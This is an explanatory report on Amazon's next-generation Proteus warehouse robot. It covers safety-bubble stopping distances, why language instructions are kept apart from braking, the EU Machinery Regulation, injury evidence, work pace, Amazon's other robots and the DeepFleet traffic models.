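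Proteus finds its position with a SLAM map that doesn't include people, so it has to detect them with its cameras and lidar as it drives. Texas Instruments describes a "safety bubble", a protective boundary around the robot. When a person comes near, the robot can change its path.

Taylor, who led the Proteus programme, said in the 2022 talk that Contreras reported that the hardware calculates the bubble for "mobile speed and separation monitoring". A robot that uses this method keeps comparing its speed with its distance from people, and slows down or stops when the gap gets too small. The software that plans the robot's movements also takes the bubble into account, picking the available path least likely to bring something inside it. If something enters anyway, the robot stops.

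Mui described a green beam that Proteus emits as it travels. In Amazon's launch video, when a person stepped into the beam, the robot waited until they had moved and then continued. The beam probably shows people where the robot is heading, while the lidar detects them with light they can't see. Amazon hasn't said whether the edge of the beam matches the edge of the bubble. If the bubble is larger, a worker can stay out of the green light and still hold up the robot.

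Proteus also chirps when something is in front of it. Amazon says this alerts everyone that the robot has detected them and will avoid them. Silence could mean that nothing is in the way or that the robot has missed something. A chirp is easy to miss next to a conveyor, and someone with their back to the robot won't notice the beam. The signals help workers predict what the robot will do, but the robot still has to stop for people who notice neither.

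Taylor's team made Proteus green so that nobody would confuse it with Amazon's other robots. A worker who is used to walking in front of a Proteus could be badly hurt doing the same with a robot that can't detect people. Taylor also wanted people to be able to guess how Proteus would behave, as they would with a horse or a dog, and the eyes on its front are meant to help with this.

Amazon hasn't published the rules for restarting Proteus after a stop. *Operational Safety*, a chapter from the manual of a comparable commercial robot, describes how that robot restarts. After its laser scanner triggers a stop, that robot waits at least two seconds, checks that it has room to manoeuvre and plans a way around the obstacle. If it can't find one, it fails the job and waits for the fleet software to assign another. After someone presses an emergency stop button, a person has to restart the robot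 by hand.

### How much room a loaded robot needs

The bubble has to reach at least as far as the robot travels before it comes to rest. That distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t is the reaction time between detecting a person and starting to brake, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the robot. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

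Amazon hasn't published the values needed to calculate Proteus's stopping distance, so the numbers here are illustrative. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot travels 0.45 metres before it brakes and 0.75 metres while braking, or 1.2 metres in total. If a heavy load halves the braking to 0.75 m/s², the braking distance doubles and the total becomes 1.95 metres.

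If a load doubles the robot's mass and the braking force stays the same, the robot takes twice the distance to stop from a given speed. Stronger brakes would help only up to a point, because boxes can slide forward and a tall cart can tip. A cart whose centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor and 0.3 metres behind the front edge of its support will start to tip when it slows at about 2.9 m/s² (0.3 times the acceleration of gravity). Amazon's floor monitors look for spills, which also helps the robot stop, since a wet patch reduces its grip.

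A gap of 1.2 metres is enough only if the person stands still. The unloaded robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres, so the gap must be about 3.3 metres. With the heavy load, the robot takes 2.3 seconds to stop and the gap grows to 5.6 metres. A safety zone that long would make the robot stop constantly in a busy aisle.

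Driving more slowly is the better solution. At half the speed, the loaded robot stops in 0.6 metres instead of 1.95, and the gap it needs from an approaching walker shrinks to 2.7 metres. Brennan also told Vision Systems Design that such robots move slowly for safety.

Parked carts can hide people. If someone steps out from behind a cart 1 metre ahead, the loaded robot can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 1.0 metre per second or less. It therefore has to slow down near places its sensors can't reach, even when it has detected nobody. The areas around workstations are full of such places, so the new Proteus will probably spend more of its time driving slowly. In the earlier example with two robots, the truck cart had a 4-minute trip and 2 minutes to spare. If that trip assumed a speed of 1.5 metres per second and the robot had to travel the whole way at 1.0, it would take 6 minutes,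 with no time to spare.

### Why the language system shouldn't control the stop

Amazon hasn't described how the new Proteus's language system will relate to its brakes. The safest arrangement is to have no connection between them.

In such a design, the worker's message can affect only the job, the route and the planner's steering and speed commands. A separate safety controller reads the scanners and stops the wheels when something enters the safety zone around the robot, whatever the planner has commanded. If the software reads "door 15" as "door 50", the cart goes to the wrong door, but the robot still stops for anyone who enters that zone on the way.

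Language models are also too slow for this work. In the fleet test by Tuzov and colleagues, a small model averaged 9.5 seconds. A robot driving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 14 metres in that time, so typing "stop" can't replace a stop button. And engineers can test a short safety program against a fixed list of conditions, which they can't do for a model that accepts any sentence a worker might write.

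Job instructions can affect safety in ways that are easy to overlook. The sample job for cart C-2207 gave its weight as 310 kilograms. If the safety controller used that number to set the size of the bubble, a wrong entry could make the bubble too short for the real load. The robot should weigh the cart itself or always allow for the heaviest one. A worker who adds "hurry" to a message may reasonably get an earlier place in the queue, but the word must not raise the robot's speed limit.

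Even with a separate stop, a robot that misreads an instruction could drive safely to a fire exit and leave a cart in front of it. To prevent that, the software needs a fixed list of places where the robot may not go or put anything down, and no message should be able to change that list.

Public information about the earlier Proteus is consistent with a separate safety system. Texas Instruments says that its processors contain a "safety island", which runs hardware diagnostics and can trigger a shutdown if it detects a fault, and that they work with a separate microcontroller. It also reports that Proteus has a certificate for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, on a four-level scale of how reliably a safety function works. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If Amazon had 2,000 Proteus robots (an invented number) working 17½ hours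 a day, they would run for almost 12.8 million hours a year, and the limit would allow up to about 12 such failures in that time. Most would hurt nobody, since a person would also have to be in the way at the time.

Even so, a language model that gets one request in 17 wrong could not come close to meeting that requirement. But Texas Instruments doesn't specify which functions the certificate covers, and its 2024 account predates the new Proteus. If Amazon changes the sensors, braking or safety software, it will have to show again that the stop works.

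AI cameras can help detect people, and a simpler backup is useful here too. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, describes a system for industrial sites that combines AI person detection with conventional motion detection. The motion detection is meant to catch people the AI may miss because they are partly hidden or look unfamiliar, for example in protective clothing.

### The rules in Europe from January 2027

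Taylor said the earlier Proteus complies with R15.08, a voluntary American standard for industrial mobile robots. The closest international equivalent, ISO 3691-4, is also voluntary. It covers driverless industrial trucks, including how they detect people and brake, and how a site prepares the areas where they drive. Amazon would be wise to follow it, and customers and inspectors often expect it, but the legal obligation comes from other sources.

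The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets that obligation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive written on the assumption that every mobile machine had a driver or operator. Some older guides give 14 January, a date the EU corrected soon after publishing the regulation, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm. The EU has since amended the regulation twice, in 2024 for emergencies in the single market and in July 2026 for AI, but has not moved the date. Amazon's launch window is the first half of 2027, which begins only 19 days before the regulation applies, so the new rules will almost certainly apply to the new Proteus.

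The regulation treats a company that makes a machine and puts it into service for its own use as a manufacturer, so Amazon isn't exempt just because it doesn't sell Proteus. Amazon would have to assess the risks, document the design and attach the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed by the European Commission for this purpose is presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. No confirmation was found that ISO 3691-4 has this status under the new regulation.

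The regulation has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", whose essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". Such a machine must either stay in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. The barrier around Dartford's Hercules robots corresponds to the enclosed zone, while Proteus has to rely on detection.

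Several other rules are relevant to plain-language instructions, though none mentions them. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a person gives orders through a remote supervisory function. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Lost wireless connections, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human mistakes, which surely include a mistyped door number, must not create a hazard. Together, these rules come close to requiring that braking be kept separate from language, as described above.

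The rules on supervision are harder to apply to plain-language instructions. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a function that sends information and alerts to a human supervisor, and the machine may not run when this function is off. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area directly or indirectly. A request to send three carts to station 12 goes beyond those actions, and a packer who typed it and went back to work couldn't meet the visibility condition. Amazon will presumably treat such a request as an ordinary job, like those from the warehouse management system, and make somebody else the supervisor.

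Official guidance may settle this, but it wasn't ready in November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November, the Commission had released four chapters, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editors were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines and hadn't fully approved those on AI safety functions.

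### When the safety function itself uses machine learning

The law is strictest where machine learning performs a safety function. The regulation's higher-risk categories include safety components and built-in systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body has to assess these products, rather than the manufacturer alone.

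The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the much more common kind that learns during development and then stays fixed. If Proteus uses a fixed neural network to recognize people and stop for them, Amazon needs to know which reading applies. The definition hardly matters if a laser scanner with fixed rules triggers the stop and the neural network only helps to plan a smoother path.

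The same reasoning applies to the language system. According to a UK government memorandum included in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience isn't a safety function, whereas AI whose failure could endanger people can be. A language model that only fills in transport jobs should therefore not need the compulsory outside assessment, but one that could change the speed limit or the bubble might need it. This gives Amazon a legal incentive, as well as an engineering one, to keep the language model separate from the safety controls.

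In July 2026 the European Union changed how its AI Act applies to machines. It instructed the Commission to add the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and reporting of serious incidents, to the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to follow both laws. The additions must take effect by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that studies occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects safety. If Amazon keeps to its schedule, the new Proteus will probably start work before the requirements are added, and Amazon may have to update its paperwork or its design later.

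### Different rules in Britain

The Dartford building where Amazon announced the robot is outside the EU. Great Britain still uses its 2008 machinery regulations, which implemented the old EU directive. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026) says that Britain will continue to accept CE-marked machines after 20 January 2027 if they meet the new EU requirements. The government plans to update the British rules along similar lines "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

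Amazon could therefore use one design in both Britain and the EU. The UK Government's *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026), made on 22 July, sets the conditions, including instructions in English and a risk-based design that meets the EU's safety requirements. Until Britain updates its own rules, Amazon could also choose the older British requirements for a robot it uses only in Britain.

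The EU regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, where the Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland must enforce it for machines used at work. The July 2026 change on AI in machinery applies there too, but not in Great Britain. The UK hasn't decided whether the rest of the AI Act should apply in Northern Ireland.

### Do the robots reduce injuries?

These rules mostly cover harm that a machine does directly, so injuries in a warehouse can still rise after it introduces a machine that meets all of them. Amazon makes the broader claim that workers are less likely to get hurt when they no longer do the heavy lifting. This is plausible for back strain from moving the carts, because workers no longer have to push 363 kilograms. The effect on total injuries depends on what work they do instead.

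Amazon's general safety record is in dispute. A 2024 US Senate investigation led by Bernie Sanders found that injuries at Amazon's warehouses were nearly twice as high as the industry average (Schwartz, 2025, *Meet the growing army of Amazon robots working alongside humans*). Amazon rejected the findings and called the investigation "an attempt to collect information and twist it to support a false narrative." The comparison with the industry average doesn't separate warehouses with robots from those without.

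In 2020, Reveal, the publication of the Center for Investigative Reporting, compared injury rates using internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses. It found that the rate of serious injuries from 2016 to 2019 was more than 50 percent higher at sites with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found a similar difference for 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* quotes the coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, over 54 percent more than at the others. That implies about 5.1 per 100 at the sites without robots.

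Amazon disputed which injuries Reveal counted as serious. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), the company said the recovery time it gives people inflated the numbers. Tech Brew also noted that the data show only a correlation. Amazon chose which buildings got robots, and if it put them in its busiest ones, some of the difference would have existed without them.

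The most informative study, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), found that warehouse robotics were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 US Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020 (SuchScience, *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*). Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, 2025).

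Minor injuries are normally much more common than severe ones, so the two percentages don't cancel out. Suppose a conventional warehouse has 100 injuries a year, 10 of them severe. Applying the study's figures gives 6 severe injuries and 159 others, a total of 165. Robots would reduce the total only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of it to begin with. Whether the 165 injuries are worse overall than the original 100 depends on how much weight one gives a severe injury relative to a minor one, which can't be determined from the study.

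Reveal found more serious injuries at robotic sites, while Burtch and colleagues found fewer severe ones in a similar period at the same company. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a serious injury. If an injury counts as serious because it requires time off work, as Amazon's objection suggests, a strained shoulder can qualify, and fast, repetitive work may cause that kind of injury. Both results could then be right. Burtch and colleagues also report an association, so the concern about which buildings got robots applies to their study too, unless their method fully corrected for it.

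None of this evidence measures the effect of Proteus alone. The figures from Reveal, the union coalition and Burtch and colleagues all end before Amazon unveiled the robot in 2022, and the Senate investigation, as Schwartz summarizes it, covers Amazon as a whole. The robots in the older figures were mainly the kind that brings storage pods to workers from behind a fence. Proteus does a different job, and its safety record could be better or worse.

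Amazon could find out whether Proteus affects injury rates by comparing injuries among dock workers before and after it arrived with those at similar sites that didn't get it. One building would be too small a sample. With 100 dock workers and 6 injuries a year, a drop of a fifth is about one injury, which could easily be chance. Across 25 such sites, the same drop would be from 150 injuries a year to 120, and with two years of data from before and two from after, it would be well above normal random variation. Amazon has had robots at enough sites to try this, but no such comparison has turned up.

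### Who sets the pace

Work pace is the concern that carries over most directly from the older robots. In the working-paper version of their study, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024) attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work at robotic sites. They also consider loss of variety as a possible cause, since the tasks left after automation are often repetitive. Wired's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* reported that, based on Reveal's records, managers appeared to have raised performance quotas after robots arrived.

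According to George Mason University, warehouse automation can raise productivity by as much as two- to four-fold. If a worker handles three times as many items an hour, the risk per item must fall to a third of what it was just to keep the hourly risk the same. Removing the walking doesn't by itself lower the risk per item that much, and walking may have given tired arms a rest.

Brady responded to such warnings by saying that Amazon matches its machines to people's natural pace. He also told Min that people and machines together can be more efficient in a safer environment. His answer is partly convincing for Proteus, which doesn't hand anyone an item every few seconds and drives more slowly than people walk. But how fast work arrives also depends on the number of robots. If a round trip takes nine minutes, four robots can bring a workstation a cart every 2 minutes and 15 seconds, and eight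 can bring one twice as often. Brady's reply doesn't cover the choice of how many robots to use or what quota to set at the station.

Amazon plans for the new Proteus to deliver containers to workstations. This is closer than dock work to what the pod-carrying robots did in the years that Burtch and colleagues studied. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers should avoid "a machine-determined work rate", but that rule protects the machine's operator. A packer who empties the carts that Proteus delivers, but never gives it an instruction, may not count as an operator.

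## How it differs from the earlier Proteus and Amazon's other mobile robots

Hercules, Amazon's most widely used robot, and the stronger Titan bring storage pods to workstations. Like Proteus, they are low platforms that drive under a load, lift it and carry it away. They differ from Proteus mainly in where they can work and where their jobs come from.

| | New Proteus | Earlier Proteus | Hercules | Titan |
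|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries | carts and containers | carts of packages | storage pods | pods of totes, bulky goods |
| Maximum load | not disclosed in writing; Min reported 400 kg | about 400 kg | 567 kg | about 1,134 kg |
| Works in | planned: anywhere in fulfillment centers and delivery sites where items need moving | dock areas | fenced storage floors | fenced storage floors |
| Finds its way by | not disclosed | sensors and a SLAM map, with floor targets at storage locations | floor markers | floor markers |
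| People in its space | planned | yes | authorized specialists only | authorized specialists only |
| Gets its work from | employees, in ordinary language; other sources not disclosed | warehouse management system | central planning software | central fleet controller |
| Status in 2026 | lab pilot in June; Europe planned for the first half of 2027 | in use at 25 US sites | in use, including at Dartford | in use; number of sites not disclosed |

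The details about Hercules and Titan come mainly from Amazon's article on its Shreveport site. In June 2026, FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* still described both robots as working only in restricted areas, but its wording is nearly the same as in Amazon's older article, so FreightWaves may not have checked whether this was still true.

STARK and Vulcan don't travel around the building. STARK uses a FANUC robot arm to load totes onto carts. The Robot Report wrote that Amazon plans to have it at 15 European sites by 2027, after a first pilot in Barcelona. Vulcan works at a station, where it can pick single items of up to 5 pounds (2.3 kilograms) from pods or stow items of up to 8 pounds (3.6 kilograms) in them.

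### Floor markers and a central controller

Amazon's fenced robots began with Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that Amazon bought in 2012 for $775 million. Kiva's machines followed barcode stickers on the floor and worked in caged-off areas, according to Automated Warehouse's *A decade after acquiring Kiva, Amazon unveils its first AMR*. Amazon introduced Atlas, which could move up to 750 pounds (340 kilograms), in 2014 and Hercules, which can lift 1,250 pounds (567 kilograms), in 2017. Titan followed, with a limit of 2,500 pounds. Amazon first used it at a San Antonio warehouse for bulky goods, such as small household appliances and pallets of pet food.

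In a conventional warehouse, workers walk along the shelves to collect the items in an order. Kiva's robots brought the shelves, called pods, to the workers instead. When a worker needs an item, software selects a pod that contains it and sends a robot, which drives under the pod, lifts it and carries it to the worker's station. The worker takes the item, and the robot returns the pod to storage or takes it to another station. Robots also bring pods to the workers who fill them.

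Hercules finds its position with a camera that reads a grid of coded markers on the floor. Each marker stands for a known spot, so the robot doesn't have to match walls and columns to a map as Proteus does. Between markers, it presumably tracks its position from its wheels' rotation. Suppose the markers are a metre apart. With the invented figure used earlier for wheel slip (a typical error of 30 centimetres after 20 metres), the error after one metre is 30/√20, or about 7 centimetres. The robot can correct that error at the next marker, however far it has already driven. But somebody has to install and maintain the markers, and the robot can't find its way where there are none.

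Amazon wrote that a central fleet controller tells each of these robots which path of stickers to follow. On a page of facts about its robots, Amazon also wrote that they take directions from cloud-based systems, but on a similar page it wrote that the robots themselves use AI "to map out the most efficient route". Most likely, central software chooses the route while the robot controls its own speed and stops for obstacles. This would fit the division of work that the Shreveport article describes, and a robot's own camera can't show it the traffic three aisles away.

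Min gives figures of 1,660 Hercules robots and about 21,700 pods per storage floor at Dartford. That is about 13 pods per robot, so even if every robot is carrying one, about 12 out of 13 pods are standing still. The software can save many trips by choosing a pod that holds items for several waiting orders. Martin Newton, who leads tours for Amazon, compared the traffic to a city with 5,000 cars and no traffic lights. He may have been rounding up from 4,980, the total for three floors of 1,660 robots, which would mean that pods take up three of the building's four floors.

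Hercules has a 3D camera that can distinguish people from pods and other robots, but Amazon still lets only authorized specialists onto the floor where it works. The fence protects people and probably also keeps traffic moving, because a person who stepped into an aisle would hold up the nearest robot and then those behind it. If the robots had to allow for people walking toward them, each would need several metres of clear floor ahead, as in the earlier stopping-distance example. Min watched the robots at Dartford swap positions at speed, which they could hardly do with gaps that long.

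Proteus's advantage over Amazon's other mobile robots is that it can cross a floor without a grid of markers, among people who aren't robot specialists. Its strength and shape don't set it apart. Hercules can lift about 40 percent more than the earlier Proteus, and Titan nearly three times as much, while Automated Warehouse noted that Proteus has a similar design to the Kiva robots. Titan also uses some of the same hardware as Proteus to manage its operating system, but it stays in a fenced area.

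That advantage wouldn't help much on a storage floor, where robots don't need to work near people and a full pod may be too heavy for Proteus. In 2022 a source told The Robot Report that Amazon would keep using both Proteus and the Kiva-like robots. The new Proteus is meant to work in more of the building, but it's unlikely to replace Hercules.

### DeepFleet, a traffic forecast for robots

Newton told Min that an AI system called DeepFleet helps coordinate the Hercules robots at Dartford. DeepFleet is a set of models that predict how the robots on a floor will move. Amazon announced it in June 2025 and published a technical paper that August.

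Amazon could in principle simulate the traffic using the programs that already control its robots. But Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and that a trained model can estimate the result quickly. Amazon also hopes that a model trained to predict traffic can later learn related work, such as assigning jobs, much as chatbots grew out of models trained to predict the next word.

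*DeepFleet* represents the floor as a network of marked locations, with links for the moves a robot may make between them. The data include each robot's location, the direction it faces, its goal and whether it is loaded, as well as details of the floor, such as which locations are for storage or charging. Most of the models use the recent history of these data to predict whether each robot will next drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Software updates the data with the predicted actions and feeds the result back into the model. The researchers repeated this process to forecast 60 seconds ahead.

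They compared four designs.

- The robot-centric model looks at one robot's surroundings at a time, including the 30 nearest robots and the 100 nearest floor locations.
- The robot-floor model combines each robot's recent history with a snapshot of the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture.
- The graph-floor model keeps the floor as a network and passes information between neighbouring locations.

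The researchers tested the models on seven days of records from seven floors that they had kept out of the training data.

| Design | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
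| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between a robot's predicted and actual paths, after the researchers lined the two up in time as well as possible. The congestion error depends on how much of the robots' travel time goes on waiting for each other:

delay share = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) / actual travel time

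For example, if a set of trips takes 100 seconds but would take 80 if the robots couldn't get in each other's way, the delay share is 20 percent. The congestion error is relative to that share, so an error of 3.4 percent means a forecast of about 19.3 or 20.7 percent. The image-floor model's error would mean a forecast of 57 percent.

The robot-centric model did best on both measures in the table, though the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. Even the best position error, almost nine metres, is far too large for steering a robot. The error matters less in a traffic forecast, because a robot the model wrongly puts in an aisle can offset one it wrongly leaves out.

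The models differed in size and training data as well as design, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The robot-centric model had about seven times as much data as the robot-floor model, which could explain part of its lead. But the image-floor model was the largest and had the second-most data, so its poor result probably comes from its design. Its predictions included robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. The researchers suspect that a method built to find large shapes in pictures isn't suited to robots that each take up one pixel.

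The graph-floor model came second on position with only 13 million parameters. The researchers extrapolated from a series of training runs to a model about 80 times as large. They estimated that a version with about 1 billion parameters would use its computing power best if trained on about 6.6 million recorded stretches of floor traffic. They expected the training to take a few weeks on a small cluster of advanced processors, but hadn't done it when they wrote the paper.

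### The 10 percent claim

In its June 2025 announcement, Amazon credited DeepFleet with improving the fleet's travel time by 10 percent. The paper measures how well the models predict traffic, not whether the robots arrive sooner, so it doesn't test this claim. Amazon hasn't published which floors the figure covers, what it compared them with, or whether it measured or projected the gain. In the full statement, reprinted in Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025), DeepFleet "will improve" travel efficiency but already "coordinates" the robots.

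If DeepFleet cuts travel time by 10 percent only by preventing delays, robots must have spent at least 10 percent of their travel time waiting for each other before Amazon introduced it. If they spent 20 percent waiting, as in the example, DeepFleet would have to halve the delays. It could also save time by assigning jobs to closer robots, in which case congestion could have been lower.

Amazon Science wrote that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, but the same article ends by describing congestion forecasts as the first use and task assignment as a longer-term goal. Forecasting congestion is the better-supported use because the paper's tests come closest to it. Newton's remark suggests that DeepFleet was working in some form at Dartford by June 2026, but a tour guide's summary can't show how much it decides.

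### Does DeepFleet direct Proteus?

Amazon has not said that DeepFleet covers Proteus. In its June 2025 statement, Amazon promises to make the "entire fleet" smarter and mentions Proteus a few paragraphs later, but that later passage lists Amazon's kinds of robot without connecting DeepFleet to any particular one. Amazon had just deployed its millionth robot and had robots at more than 300 sites, so it could claim a 10 percent gain for the whole fleet without including Proteus.

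According to the paper, however, Amazon trained the models on floors where robots carry pods and floors where robots with small conveyor belts on top carry single packages. On both kinds of floor, robots move between fixed locations and turn in steps of 90 or 180 degrees, while Proteus steers freely. The models also have no data about people walking through the aisles, who cause many of the delays on an open floor.

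Amazon could probably adapt these models. The robot-centric design can accommodate new kinds of object, which might include people and the carts they push. Amazon could also gather enough training data fairly quickly. The hypothetical fleet of 2,000 earlier Proteus robots, each working 17½ hours a day, would produce 35,000 robot-hours of data a day and match the 5 million used for the robot-centric model in under five months. Predicting people's movements would be harder because, unlike the robots, people have no recorded goal.

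Amazon has advertised for a scientist to help develop AI models for a fleet of "structured and autonomous mobile robots", which shows that it is at least interested in extending DeepFleet to Proteus. "Structured" presumably refers to robots that follow a grid, and "autonomous" would include Proteus. The advert describes future work, so DeepFleet may later be extended to Proteus, but nothing published shows that this has happened.

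### New robot or new software?

Amazon has announced two planned differences for the new Proteus, a wider working area and instructions in ordinary language.

The difference in where the two robots can work is less clear than the announcement suggests. In June 2026 Amazon and Davey said the earlier robot worked only in dock areas, but Amazon's Shreveport article had already described it as able to "navigate freely throughout a site", and the Titan announcement had described it as moving autonomously "throughout our facilities". The older descriptions were probably about what the navigation system could do, while the 2026 one is about where Amazon uses the robot. If so, something other than its sensors may have kept the earlier robot near the trucks. Amazon may have needed better software for crowded areas, more floor targets or a reason to send the robot there.

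Amazon hasn't disclosed the new robot's sensors, speed or computers, and it hasn't published the earlier robot's speed. Min reported a limit of 400 kilograms, the same as before, so there is no sign that the new robot is stronger. Amazon said the robot will "go much further" and immediately listed the parts of the building where it will work, so the phrase refers to the range of jobs, not the battery. FreightWaves wrote that the robot is designed to "travel much further than the original", which sounds like a longer range on one charge.

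The Verge may be right that the design hasn't changed much, but Amazon's publicity photographs may not show the new robot. Even if the body is similar, the hardware inside could be new. The earlier Proteus, for example, looks like a Kiva robot but has very different sensors.

Amazon also tends to reuse parts and improve its robots gradually. It took Titan's battery system from Hercules and its obstacle detection from another robot, Xanthus, and it has kept updating Hercules since 2017. So "next generation" could mean anything from a new machine to the old one with a new computer or new software. The difference matters most for the 25 US sites, because if only the software changed, Amazon could give the robots there the same abilities without replacing them. It has announced no such upgrade.
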